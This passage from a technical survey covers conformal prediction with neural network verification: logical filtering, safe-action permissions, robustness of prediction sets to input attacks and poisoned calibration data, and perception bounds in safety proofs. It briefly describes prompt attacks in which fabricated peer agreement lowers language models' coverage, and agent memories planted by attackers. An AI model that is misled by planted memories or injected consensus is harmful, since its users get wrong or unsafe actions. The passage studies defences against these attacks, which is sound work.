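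Many quantities, such as proportions, always lie between two known values. *Conformalized Regression for Continuous Bounded Outcomes* (2025) proves that its conformal intervals for such quantities keep their coverage.

For labels, the constraint can be a logical formula. Ledaguenel, Hudelot and Khouadjia (2024), in *Neurosymbolic Conformal Classification*, study images that can have several labels at once. Neurosymbolic methods combine neural networks with logical rules. With k possible labels there are 2ᵏ combinations, many of which may be impossible. Suppose a neural network can tag a road in a camera image as dry, wet, icy or any combination of these, and a rule says that no road is both dry and icy. *Semantic filtering* removes every combination that breaks the rule from the prediction set. It takes little computing time, and it preserves coverage as long as all true labels obey the rule.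 If an otherwise dry road had a frozen patch, the filter would remove the correct answer, whatever probability the network gave it.

Ledaguenel and colleagues also propose putting the rule into the score. *Semantic conditioning* gives forbidden combinations a probability of zero and rescales the others to sum to one. This works better with exceptions, because a calibration image that breaks the rule gets the worst possible score, and enough such images raise the threshold until the set includes every combination. The rank argument therefore still guarantees coverage, unless the software leaves out forbidden combinations regardless of the threshold. However, rescaling requires computing the total probability of all permitted combinations, which is intractable for some formulas.

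Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models*, apply rules to two prediction sets together. Their networks first identify concepts in an image, such as two handwritten digits, and then derive a label, such as the sum of the digits. Their method, COCOCO, builds one conformal set for the concepts and one for the label. It then removes labels that don't follow from any concepts in the set, and concepts that don't lead to any label in the set. If the rules are correct and complete, the true label stays in its set whenever both original sets contain the true values. If each original set has a 10% miss rate, the union bound gives at least 80% coverage.

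On chest X-rays, where the concepts are symptoms and the label is their number, COCOCO's sets contained an average of 2.90 combinations of symptoms, compared with 5.30 for an earlier method. But COCOCO's sets had 83% coverage, compared with 91% for the earlier method, so the original 90% coverage did not hold after the logical clean-up.

Incomplete rules weaken the bound further. In one set of photographs, dogs and horses have the same listed attributes, as do cars and trucks, so the correct attributes identify the correct class only 80% of the time. The guaranteed label coverage falls to 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.62, although the measured coverage was 89%.

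### Acting only when every answer is safe

Constraints can also determine when a system may act. Suppose the software lets a car wait until it is 15 metres from an obstacle before braking, but only if every distance in the prediction interval is at most 15 metres. An interval of 7 to 13 metres permits this, and one of 11 to 17 metres doesn't. If the software permits late braking and the car then needs more than 15 metres, the true distance must lie outside the interval. Hence

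P(permitted and unsafe) ≤ P(interval misses) ≤ α.

*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) supports this use of prediction sets. It shows that judging each action by its worst outcome in the set is the best rule for someone who wants a result guaranteed with a stated probability, averaged over all cases.

The bound is conservative because a car that stops sooner than the interval predicts also counts as a miss, even though nobody is in danger. *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems* (2026) proves that calibrating the decision directly never requires a larger threshold than calibrating the prediction set. In the braking example, the engineer could score each stop by how far it exceeded its prediction, rather than by the absolute error. Stops that were shorter than predicted would then not widen the margin.

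However, α limits the unsafe permissions as a share of all cases, including those in which the software refused. A passenger in a car that is about to brake late needs to know the risk among permitted cases, which is

P(unsafe | permitted) ≤ α / P(permitted).

If the software permits half the cases, a 10% bound over all cases becomes a 20% bound over the permitted ones. If it permits a tenth or fewer, the bound is 100% and guarantees nothing.

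Selection can concentrate errors in this way. In *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach*, Solomon, Roquain and colleagues (2026) note that a set containing every label can't miss, so all the misses are among the sets that rule out at least one label. Those are the sets people act on. In the braking example, underestimating the distance also makes the software more likely to give permission.

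*Releasing Low-Carbon Concrete Mixes on Model Predictions* (Upadhye, 2026) measured this effect for producers who must release a new concrete mix before its 28-day strength test is complete. The study used 103 laboratory mixes and repeated the release decision 300 times with different random splits of the data. A statistical model predicted strength with a typical error of 0.9 megapascals, compared with a spread of 7.8 across the mixes. For the lowest-carbon mix that the model rated as strong enough, the stated probability of meeting the requirement averaged 98.5%, but the selected mix met it in only 72.7% of the repetitions. Choosing the lowest-carbon acceptable mix favours mixes whose strength the model overestimates.

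Upadhye then tried a conformal rule. It picked a candidate at random from the eligible mixes, rather than the most favourable one, and set a safety margin using other eligible mixes that had been through a strength test. The producer released the candidate only if its predicted strength, minus the margin, met the requirement. With α = 0.10, at most 10% of all decisions would release a mix that failed. But the rule released a mix in only 14.6% of decisions, so the guaranteed compliance among released mixes was just

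1 − 0.10/0.146 = 0.315.

The released mixes did much better than this, with 379 of 394 (96%) meeting the requirement. But at one carbon limit, only 14 of 18 did. Eighteen mixes are too few for a precise estimate, but the result is a reason not to treat 90% as a minimum for released mixes. Upadhye also compared the carbon cost and the cost of failures under several policies. The conformal rule was never the best, and reusing a tested recipe or adding a fixed strength margin worked better.

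The same arithmetic applies to AI agents that act for a user. *SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) describes a check for agents that rely on stored memories, which may be out of date or planted by an attacker. Before an agent deletes a folder, for example, the check lists possible states of the world, such as "the folder is temporary" and "the folder is now shared". It then forms a conformal set from these states and permits the action only if it is safe in every state in the set.

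In a simulation with α = 5%, 2.5% of all episodes ended in an unsafe action. But the agent acted in only 47.2% of episodes, so about 5.3% of its actions were unsafe. When the agent could first run up to two tests to rule out possible states, it acted in every episode, and the share of episodes ending in an unsafe action rose only slightly, to 2.6%.

The check can also fail because the true state isn't on the list. If this happens with probability β, the chance of an unsafe action is at most α + β, by the same reasoning as for inputs outside a verified region. With β = 2%, Akewar and Ranjan measured an unsafe action rate of 3.9%, below the bound of 7%.

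A stronger guarantee for the permitted cases requires a different kind of calibration. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) targets selection-conditional coverage, which is coverage given that the procedure selected the case. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α for each action, given that the decision maker takes it. The method requires a finite list of actions.

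In a test on chest X-rays with four possible diagnoses and α = 5%, the method was the only one in the comparison to reach the target for every action. Its prediction sets contained 3.37 diagnoses on average, only slightly more than the 3.25 for a method with just a marginal guarantee. Both methods ruled out fewer than one of the four diagnoses on average.

Some guarantees condition on an action being unsafe rather than on a safety filter accepting it. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) describes a robot whose filter accepts at most a share α of the actions that would cause a spill. This doesn't limit the share of accepted actions that would cause one. Suppose 500 of 1,000 proposed actions would cause spills and α = 0.1. The filter may accept 50 of those 500. If it also accepts only 50 harmless actions, half of all accepted actions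 would cause spills.

### Whether one guarantee ranks above the other

In *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) argue that neither verification nor conformal prediction gives the stronger guarantee. Verification covers every case in a stated set, but the set may be the wrong one. For example, a proof about small pixel changes doesn't help against a genuine photograph with a false caption. Conformal prediction needs no such set, but its guarantee fails when new data differ from the calibration data. The researchers suggest using verification where someone can write a specification and conformal methods elsewhere.

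The zero network and the network with a spike each have one guarantee and lack the other, which supports the claim that neither guarantee ranks higher. This is because the guarantees concern different statements, one about the network's output and one about the true answer. For a single statement, a proof is stronger than a high probability. A proof that the output never exceeds 2 in a region implies that it stays within 2 with probability 1 for any distribution of inputs in that region, but a high probability that the output stays within 2 doesn't imply that it never exceeds 2.

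Kekatos and colleagues also describe the two methods as points on a single trade-off. That doesn't fit the side-by-side combination, which gives the engineer both guarantees for the same network without weakening either. The suggested division of labour is also too simple, because the stopping-distance network needs both methods.

The survey describes, as one example, a fact-checking system that may abstain, with a conformal limit on the error rate among the claims it accepts. Ordinary coverage doesn't provide that limit, as the concrete mixes show. The system would need a method calibrated for accepted cases, such as the one by Solomon and colleagues, which keeps the expected share of misses among selected cases at or below α.

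Kekatos and colleagues found no framework for combining guarantees about the parts of a fact-checking system into a guarantee about its final verdict. The union bound can do this in simple cases, provided that each part's guaranteed output meets the conditions the next part requires. Five parts that each fail in at most 2% of cases then give a system that works in at least 90%. But all five rates must refer to the same cases. If a later part receives only the claims that an earlier one accepted, its failure rate on those claims may be higher than the rate measured on all claims.

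## Using a verifier to keep coverage under adversarial input changes

Suppose the engineer's car reports a speed of 0.5 and a wetness of 0.5. The network predicts 1.0, and the margin of 0.3 gives the interval [0.7, 1.3], or 7 to 13 metres. The car needs 12.5 metres to stop, so the interval contains the true distance. Now suppose an attacker can shift each sensor reading by up to 0.1. Lowering both readings to 0.4 lowers the prediction to 0.8 and the interval to [0.5, 1.1], or 5 to 11 metres. The interval no longer contains the true distance, which is still 12.5 metres because the road and the brakes haven't changed.

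Tampering breaks exchangeability because the attacker leaves the 19 calibration stops alone and picks the change that makes the new stop's error large. The rank argument then fails, since it needs that error to be equally likely to take any of the 20 places. *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (Gendler, Weng and colleagues, 2022) reports an attack on a classifier of images from CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The attack reduced the coverage of the classifier's 90% prediction sets to about 30%.

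Robust coverage is coverage that survives any change within the perturbation radius ε. If x is the clean input, y its true answer and x̃ the altered input, the requirement is

P(C(x̃) contains y for every x̃ within ε of x) ≥ 1 − α.

Because "for every" is inside the probability, the guarantee holds even if the attacker studies the input, the true answer and the threshold before choosing a change. If it were outside, the guarantee would only cover an attacker who fixes one change in advance and applies it to every input.

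The radius also depends on how one measures a change. In the braking example, ε limits the change in each reading separately, so it bounds the ℓ∞ norm of the change. Most image experiments use the ℓ₂ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values.

### Verification at test time

*Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) uses a neural network verifier to restore coverage. Its method, VRCP, runs the verifier either on each new input (VRCP-I) or on the calibration examples (VRCP-C).

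VRCP-I calibrates on clean data and sets the threshold q in the usual way. An attacker may already have altered a new input x̃, so for each candidate answer y, the verifier computes a lower bound s⊥(x̃, y) on the nonconformity scores of all inputs within ε of x̃. The prediction set contains every candidate whose lower bound is at most q.

The proof takes two steps. If x̃ is within ε of x, then x is also within ε of x̃, so the clean input is among those that the verifier considered. Hence, whenever ordinary conformal prediction would have covered the clean input,

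s⊥(x̃, y) ≤ S(x, y) ≤ q,

and the robust set contains the true answer. Ordinary coverage of the clean input has probability at least 1 − α, so robust coverage does too. The first inequality holds for every permitted x̃ at once, which is why it makes no difference when the attacker chooses or how much the attacker knows.

In the braking example, the car receives (0.5, 0.5), and the true readings lie somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. The sum of the readings is then between 0.8 and 1.2, and the ReLU of their difference is between 0 and 0.2. Interval bound propagation gives a range of [0.6, 1.2] for the clean prediction. Any distance within 0.3 of that range could have a low enough score, so the interval widens from [0.7, 1.3] to [0.3, 1.5]. Linear bounds raise the lower limit on the prediction to 0.7, which gives [0.4, 1.5]. The exact bounds on the prediction are [0.8, 1.2], which give [0.5, 1.5].

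All three intervals are valid because the proof requires the verifier to be sound but not complete. A looser verifier only adds distances to the interval. Here interval arithmetic adds 2 metres that are not needed to protect against the attack.

For classification, the verifier bounds the probability that the network gives each label. In the earlier camera example, a label needed a probability of at least 0.3, so "icy" at 0.10 stayed out of the set. If the verifier can't rule out a probability of 0.32 for "icy" on some image within ε, VRCP-I adds that label. With conformalized quantile regression, the method lowers the low estimate to its smallest possible value, raises the high estimate to its largest, then applies the usual threshold to both.

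### Verification at calibration time

For each calibration example, VRCP-C uses the verifier to compute an upper bound on the score that an attacker could cause by changing the input within ε, with the true answer held fixed. The new threshold q⊤ is the k-th smallest of these bounds. At test time, VRCP-C compares the ordinary score of the received input with q⊤ and doesn't need the verifier.

To see why this works, let T be the exact highest score within ε of an example. The clean examples are exchangeable and T is the same function of each, so the T values are exchangeable as well. By the rank argument, the new example's T is at most the k-th smallest calibration T with probability at least 1 − α. When that happens, every permitted x̃ satisfies

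S(x̃, y) ≤ T ≤ k-th smallest calibration T ≤ q⊤.

The last inequality holds because a sound verifier never returns a value below the exact highest score. We don't need to compute T for the new example, and we couldn't without the clean input and the true answer. The attacker's timing again makes no difference, because T already allows for the worst choice.

In the example network, changing each reading by 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.2. With exact bounds, the highest errors are at most 0.2 above the ordinary ones, so the threshold rises from 0.3 to at most 0.5. A received reading of (0.5, 0.5) then gets an interval no wider than [0.5, 1.5]. In general, the two forms give different intervals because VRCP-C adds the same amount everywhere, while VRCP-I adds more where the network is more sensitive.

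Neither form removes the luck of the calibration draw, so an unlucky calibration set can still leave robust coverage below its target.

### Verification time and changes of radius

The choice between the two forms depends mostly on whether the engineer can accept a delay during calibration or at each prediction. On an Nvidia A40 graphics processor, Jeary and colleagues' verifier took about 0.5 seconds per image for their CIFAR10 network and 7.2 seconds for a larger one. At 7.2 seconds per image, VRCP-C needs about nine hours for 4,500 calibration images, but only once. VRCP-I adds 7.2 seconds to every prediction, which is far too long for automatic braking in a car.

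VRCP-I handles a change of radius better than VRCP-C. If the engineer learns that the attacker can shift readings by 0.15 rather than 0.1, VRCP-I keeps its threshold and verifies new inputs over a larger region, while VRCP-C has to verify the whole calibration set again. VRCP-I can also use a different radius for each input.

### What the sets cost in size

Jeary and colleagues tested both forms on CIFAR10, CIFAR100 (100 classes) and TinyImageNet (200 classes), with 50 random splits into 4,500 calibration and 5,000 test images. They computed bounds with CROWN or α-CROWN. They attacked the images with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges an image in the direction that most increases the network's error. The attack's ℓ₂ radius was 0.03 on CIFAR10 and 0.02 on the other two datasets. For a target coverage of 90%, the table gives coverage under attack and the average number of labels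 per set. RSCP+ and its variant PTT are rival methods based on random noise.

| Method | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal | 87.8%, 1.72 labels | 89.0%, 6.70 labels | 88.6%, 38.2 labels |
| VRCP-I | 98.6%, 4.45 labels | 97.1%, 22.5 labels | 95.8%, 72.5 labels |
| VRCP-C | 99.5%, 5.02 labels | 98.3%, 23.7 labels | 96.5%, 77.8 labels |
| RSCP+ | 100%, all 10 labels | 100%, all 100 labels | 100%, all 200 labels |
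| RSCP+ with PTT | 98.3%, 8.36 labels | 92.5%, 26.4 labels | 93.1%, 90.6 labels |

VRCP kept the coverage its theorem guarantees, but it needed much larger prediction sets to do so. On CIFAR10, the attack lowered the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction by only about two percentage points, and restoring that coverage made the sets 2.6 times as large. They contained an average of 4.45 of the ten labels, so they ruled out little.

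Some over-coverage is unavoidable because the method accounts for the worst permitted change to every input, which a real attack may not find. Loose verifier bounds add more, and a second CIFAR10 experiment suggests that their effect is large. With an ℓ∞ radius of 0.001, the attack reduced ordinary coverage about as much as in the first experiment, to 87.2%, but VRCP-I covered 94.7% with an average of only 2.26 labels per prediction set.

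These radii are small. When pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1, an ℓ₂ change of 0.03 can shift a single colour value by about eight levels on the usual 0–255 brightness scale, or all 3,072 values in a CIFAR10 image by about a seventh of a level each.

The case for VRCP is stronger in regression. In a simulated game called "Adversary", two agents try to reach a landmark while avoiding a third. The network receives the starting positions and predicts a range for the total reward over the next five steps. With each input changed by up to 0.04, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell to 74.5%. VRCP-I raised coverage to 98.5% with intervals 74% longer, and VRCP-C raised it to 96.6% with intervals 64% longer. With each input changed by up to 0.01, VRCP-C reached 91.0% coverage with intervals only 11% longer.

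All of these networks are small. The CIFAR10 classifier has four layers and about 77% accuracy, and the TinyImageNet classifier has six layers and about 30% accuracy. For large networks, Jeary and colleagues expect complete verifiers to take too long and incomplete ones to give bounds too loose to use. Their theorem holds for any sound verifier, so better verifiers would improve the method without a new proof.

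### Averaging over random noise

Randomized smoothing doesn't need a verifier. Gendler and colleagues used it in RSCP, the first method designed to give conformal sets robust coverage. RSCP scores many copies of an image, each with random noise added, and averages the scores. Two images that differ slightly produce almost the same collection of noisy copies, so their average scores must be close, whatever network is used. The method therefore works even when the network's weights are secret.

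For a base score S between 0 and 1 and normally distributed noise v with standard deviation σ, the smoothed score is

S̃(x, y) = Φ⁻¹(average of S(x + v, y) over the noise),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A change with an ℓ₂ length of at most ε moves S̃ by at most ε/σ. RSCP therefore calibrates on clean images and adds ε/σ to the threshold. For example, if σ is twice ε, the shift is 0.5. A threshold at an average score of 0.80 corresponds to S̃ = 0.84, which rises to 1.34, so the method keeps labels with an average score of up to 0.91.

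The theorem relies on an average over all possible noise, but a computer can only estimate that average from a limited number of noisy copies. Gendler and colleagues left a bound on the estimation error to future work. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (Yan, Romano and Weng, 2024) pointed out that the guarantee is invalid in practice without such a bound. Bounding the error separately for every calibration image doesn't solve the problem, because the bounds are very unlikely to all hold at once. With 10,000 images and 99.9% confidence in each bound, the chance that they all hold is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.0045%.

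Yan and colleagues' RSCP+ uses the noisy estimate itself as the score. Calibration and clean test images receive noise in the same way, so their estimates are exchangeable and the rank argument requires no error bound. RSCP+ needs an error bound only to relate the clean test image to the altered one, and applies it to the estimates for both. With N noisy copies, each estimate is off by more than b = √(−ln β / 2N) in the harmful direction with probability at most β. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of the two is off by that much is at most 2β, so RSCP+ compensates by calibrating at 1 − α + 2β instead of 1 − α.

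The correction greatly enlarges the prediction sets. With Yan and colleagues' settings of 256 copies and β = 0.001, b is 0.116. The threshold of 0.80 in the example above rises to 0.916 after the first error allowance, 0.970 after the shift for the attack, and 1.09 after the second error allowance. No score exceeds 1, so the set contains every label. The sets also contained every label on CIFAR10, CIFAR100 and ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

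PTT, a transformation of the base scores, makes RSCP+ useful again by leaving fewer scores just above the threshold, so that raising the threshold adds fewer labels to the set. With it, Yan and colleagues cut the CIFAR10 sets to 2.29 labels at an ℓ₂ radius of 0.125. Jeary and colleagues measured 8.36 labels for the same method at a quarter of that radius, probably mainly because they used a different network. Theirs was small and trained without noise, while Yan and colleagues used a deep classifier trained on noisy images. The table above therefore shows smoothing on a network poorly suited to it, and it doesn't establish that verification gives smaller sets in general.

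*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) reduces the computation needed for smoothing by using only one noisy copy per image. It bounds the loss of coverage directly, rather than the change in the scores. If coverage is c on clean images with noise added, it is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(c) − ε/σ) on altered images with noise added. To guarantee 90% coverage when σ is twice ε, the method calibrates at 96.3%, which requires at least 26 calibration examples instead of 9. The prediction sets are about as large as those of an earlier method that needs 70 to 110 copies per image. The method also works for regression.

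This guarantee is an average over the noise, and it holds only if the attacker doesn't know the noise in advance. If the noise is fixed, an attacker can choose an input change that breaks coverage. VRCP's guarantee doesn't depend on keeping noise secret from the attacker.

### Networks that cannot change quickly

Another option is to build the network with a known limit on its sensitivity that holds for every input. A function is L-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. For the braking network, L is 2 when each reading can change separately. A shift of 0.1 then moves the prediction by at most 0.2, so the interval [0.7, 1.3] widens to [0.5, 1.5], the same as with exact verification.

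L is hard to find. Multiplying the limits of the separate layers is easy but overestimates L. In the example, the first layer can turn a shift of 0.1 into 0.2 in each of two sums, and the last layer subtracts one sum from the other, so this method gives a maximum change of 0.4. The interval becomes [0.3, 1.7]. The overestimate usually grows with the number of layers.

*Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* solves this by constraining every layer during training so that the network is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ₂ norm. The bound on the score is then the same for every input, and adding it at calibration gives the same prediction set as adding it at test time. Prediction takes hardly longer than in ordinary conformal prediction. As in VRCP, the bound provably holds for every input, and only the coverage guarantee on clean inputs is probabilistic.

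On CIFAR10 at a radius of 0.03, the sets averaged 1.72 labels, with 94.9% coverage. VRCP-I's sets had averaged 4.45 labels, but on a network not trained for robustness. A fairer comparison used the same Lipschitz-bounded network, with 10.7 million parameters, for several methods. The Lipschitz method averaged 1.89 labels per set and took 10 seconds. A smoothing method from *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) averaged 2.30 labels and took 2,615 seconds with 1,024 noisy copies. VRCP with CROWN ran out of memory.

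On ImageNet at a radius of 0.02, the Lipschitz method returned 111 labels out of 1,000, with 97.4% coverage, in 0.012 seconds per image. The smoothing method returned all 1,000 labels in 7.9 seconds, but it was run on a different network. A set of 111 labels is more informative than the full set, but few users could act on it.

The faster method requires training a special network, and its guarantee covers only the ℓ₂ norm, while VRCP works with any norm its verifier supports. Standard attention layers have no global Lipschitz bound, so the method can't be used on most of today's largest models.

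The same research found a second error in the original RSCP work, in the minimum coverage that Gendler and colleagues stated for ordinary sets under attack. That minimum depends on the particular calibration set, but the coverage it is supposed to bound is an average over all calibration sets, so the bound can fail. The corrected method estimates worst-case coverage on separate labelled examples and gives bounds that hold for every radius at once with a chosen probability. An engineer can keep the small ordinary sets and use these bounds to find out how much coverage an attack could remove.

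### Cheaper certificates that are sometimes wrong

A robustness certificate has a narrower purpose than a prediction set. It establishes that no change within ε alters the network's chosen label, whether or not that label is correct. Smoothing can certify large image classifiers, but it takes about 2,000 runs of the network per image. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) replaces most of that work with a proxy certificate, a test that takes little compute but may be wrong at a controlled rate.

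The calibration uses 200 to 500 unlabelled images. The expensive certificate runs on each of them, and only the images that it fails to certify count as possible mistakes. The method then looks for the lowest confidence threshold at which noisy copies of those images rarely pass, with an allowance for the attack. At test time the proxy adds noise to the image once and approves the label if the network's confidence exceeds the threshold. Conformal risk control gives the guarantee

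P(the attack has changed the label and the proxy approves it) ≤ α.

On ImageNet with a radius of 0.14 and α = 5%, the proxy approved 56.1% of images, compared with 70.1% for full smoothing. The proxy method took 51 runs of the network per image instead of 2,000. Both methods use 50 runs to choose the label, but certification then takes one run with the proxy and 1,950 with full smoothing. The measured rate of false approvals was 2.3%. Running full smoothing whenever the proxy does not approve an image raises approvals to 72.4%, at an average of 829 runs. The proxy's performance drops quickly at larger radii. At 0.5, it approved 29.0% of images, compared with 54.7% for full smoothing.

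Deterministic certificates also exist for ImageNet. The best one that Zargarbashi and colleagues list, for the LipNeXt network, certifies a correct label for 41.2% of images at about the same radius, compared with 48.5% for the proxy and 56.1% for full smoothing. But LipNeXt's certificates hold for every certified image, whereas the proxy's 5% is an average over all inputs.

As with other selective decisions, the error rate among approved cases can be higher. If the proxy approves 56.1% of inputs, the error rate among them is only guaranteed to be at most 0.05/0.561, or 8.9%. The guarantee also doesn't cover whether the label is correct. If the classifier mislabels 10% of clean images, the union bound only limits the chance of approving a wrong label to 15%. A user who wants a set that contains the true answer still needs one of the robust conformal methods.

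### Attacks that the radius leaves out

Every guarantee so far depends on ε, the largest input change that the engineer assumes an attacker can make. If the attacker can shift the readings by 0.2 and the calculation used 0.1, the guarantee no longer applies. The verifier can't determine the right ε, because it depends on what an attacker can do to the sensors. The clean inputs must also be exchangeable with the calibration data, as in ordinary conformal prediction.

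Many attacks can't be described by a radius around the original input. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) tests language models on prompts in which their peers agree on a wrong answer. With a separate threshold for each model and a target of 90%, coverage fell to 61% for Qwen, about 72% for Llama and about 74% for Mistral, while Gemma stayed near 90%. The attack adds several sentences, which changes too many characters for the new prompt to fall within a small region around the original question.

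Sometimes the engineer knows which inputs an attacker can change, but not by how much. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) deals with network traffic, where intruders can set some features freely, and proposes computing the score from a representation that those changes do not affect. In the car example, if an attacker can falsify the wetness but not the speed, a prediction from speed alone keeps its coverage however much the wetness is altered. The interval will be wider, because wetness helps to predict the distance.

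Attackers may also try to enlarge prediction sets instead of making them miss the true label. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (Bao, Dang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that adds as many labels as possible without requiring knowledge of α. Robust coverage doesn't prevent this, since a set with every label always contains the true one. A car that brakes late only when its whole interval is short enough would stay safe under such an attack, but it might never be allowed to brake late.

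VRCP also assumes that nobody has altered the calibration data. If an attacker lowers some of the recorded errors, the threshold will be too small from the first prediction. A simple defence is to use a higher-ranked error. Altering one record can move the ordered errors by at most one place, so with 19 stops the engineer could use the largest error instead of the 18th smallest. Protecting against two altered records would require a 20th error, but there are only 19.

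The Lipschitz method can also compute how far the threshold could move if an attacker changed a limited number of calibration images by a limited amount. With more data, this protection can enlarge the prediction sets only slightly. Allowing for 50 of 4,750 CIFAR10 images to be changed, each by up to 0.25, increased the average set size from 2.07 to 2.19 labels. This protects against altered images but not altered labels, for which *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* has a separate defence. Poisoned training data need a different approach. According to *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Scholten and Günnemann train several models on separate parts of the data and combine their predictions, which limits how many models a few corrupted examples can affect.

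## Using a conformal error bound as an assumption in a safety proof

The braking network has two inputs, so the engineer can define the region for a proof by stating that both readings lie between 0 and 1. If a car steers by camera, even a greyscale image of 400 by 600 pixels gives its network 240,000 inputs, and nobody can write down which combinations of values are pictures of a road with a wall ten metres ahead. A verifier can check small changes to one recorded picture, but the next picture will differ by much more.

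Engineers usually know the rest of the system well. Physics describes how the car moves, and the controller is a formula or a network whose weights they have. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, therefore write the system as a loop:

xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ),  yₖ = g(xₖ) + vₖ,  uₖ = h(yₖ)

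Here x is the true state, such as position and speed, f is the law of motion, and h is the controller, which turns the estimate y into a command u. The perception network is supposed to output g(x), and v is its error. In these equations, the camera, the light and the scenery affect the car only through v.

Modelling the camera itself is less promising. Formulas for lenses and laser beams omit effects such as stray reflections. A generative network could learn to generate the scenes, but someone would have to show that its images match the real world. Proving the loop above safe requires only a bound on v. The camera's error can be arbitrarily large, so no bound always holds, but conformal prediction can supply a bound that holds with a chosen probability.

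### From an error bound to a safety guarantee

Suppose a small robot measures its distance x from a wall, in metres, and moves forward by half the measured distance. If the measurement is off by v, the new distance is

x′ = x − 0.5(x + v) = 0.5x − 0.5v.

The robot starts between 0.9 and 1.1 metres from the wall, and the error is at most 0.2 in either direction. After one step, the distance is between 0.45 − 0.1 and 0.55 + 0.1, so the reachable set is [0.35, 0.65]. Applying the same rule to that interval gives [0.075, 0.425] after two steps. The robot hasn't hit the wall, provided each error was within the limit.

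This argument works for any system of this form. The verifier builds each reachable set to contain the next state for every current state in the previous set and every error within the bound. If a run starts in the initial set and its errors all stay within the bound, it must therefore stay in the reachable sets at every step. A run can leave them only after some error has exceeded the bound. If conformal prediction limits the probability of that to α over the whole run, then

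P(every state is in its reachable set) ≥ P(every error is within the bound) ≥ 1 − α.

If none of the sets touches the wall, the robot avoids it with probability at least 1 − α. The proof adds no failure probability, because the "if … then" statement it establishes always holds.

A third step gives [−0.0625, 0.3125], which includes distances beyond the wall. The proof fails here because a collision is possible, since a robot that starts at 0.9 and overestimates by 0.2 each time would hit the wall. A proof can also fail because the sets are too loose. If a verifier treats x and x + v as unrelated intervals, it gets [0.25, 0.75] after one step and [−0.225, 0.725] after two, so it cannot rule out a collision that is impossible. Geng and colleagues use their tool Verisig, which represents reachable sets as Taylor models. A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval for the remaining error,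 and the polynomial preserves much of the relationship between quantities that depend on the same x.

### Why the bound must cover the whole run

Suppose the engineer calibrates a separate 95% error bound for each of the robot's two steps. The first bound may fail in 5% of runs and the second in a different 5%, so both are guaranteed to hold in only 90% of runs. Adding failure rates in this way is called the union bound, and over 90 steps it guarantees nothing. To get 95% for the whole run with this method, each step's bound may fail in at most 0.05/90, or about 0.056%, of runs. That takes at least 1,799 calibration runs. Even with 2,000, the bound at each step is the largest error recorded at that step.

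The union bound is especially loose here because blurred pictures usually come one after another. Errors at neighbouring steps therefore tend to occur in the same runs, and the union bound counts those runs several times.

Scoring whole runs avoids this because complete runs are exchangeable if they start independently and under the same conditions, even though the steps within a run are not. The engineer can score each run by its largest error at any step and compute the usual conformal threshold from those scores. Nineteen runs are then enough for a finite 95% bound, however many steps each run has.

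The drawback is that every step gets the same bound, which has to be large enough for the worst one. Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, give each step a weight aₜ and score a run by

R = max(a₁R₁, …, a_T R_T),

where Rₜ is the error at step t. If the threshold for R is C, the bound at step t is C/aₜ. For example, if errors are typically three times as large at the second step as at the first, weights of 0.75 and 0.25 put them on the same scale. A threshold of 0.09 then gives bounds of 0.12 and 0.36. The method uses a separate set of runs to find the weights that make C smallest. The weights must sum to one, because otherwise weights of zero would always win.

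### Bounds that depend on where the system is

Time often predicts perception error poorly. Images blur at high speed, and laser scans are harder to interpret near corners. Two cars that start in different places reach the same corner at different time steps, so a time-based bound has to be large at both steps for both cars. Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025) instead let the bound depend on the system's state in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*. Geng and colleagues later extended the method to states with several dimensions.

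The method divides the possible states into M regions. For each region, it scores a run by the largest error while the system is inside it, including any return visits. It then calibrates a threshold that this error exceeds in at most a share αᵢ of runs. A run that never enters a region can't break that region's bound. If the shares αᵢ add up to α, a union bound over the handful of regions, instead of over 90 steps, guarantees that all the regional bounds hold throughout a run with probability at least 1 − α.

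The regions are defined by the true state. The car has no access to that state while driving, but it doesn't need it, because only the proof uses the regional bounds.

The regions' shares of the allowed failure rate need not be equal. Suppose a straight road and a corner are each allowed a 2.5% failure rate, for a total of 5%. Moving 1.5 percentage points from the straight to the corner might raise the straight's error bound only from 0.010 to 0.011 metres while cutting the corner's from 0.30 to 0.22. A very small share needs more data, however. Splitting 5% equally among seven regions requires at least 139 calibration runs in each.

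Geng and colleagues choose the regions and shares with a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection. It starts with 1,000 random ways of cutting the state space into boxes. In each of 100 generations it keeps the better half and refills the population by combining the survivors' cuts and shares and changing some at random. Computing reachable sets for tens of thousands of candidates would take far too long, so the algorithm ranks them by a cheaper measure:

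loss = sum of γᵗ wᵢ ηᵢ over all recorded states

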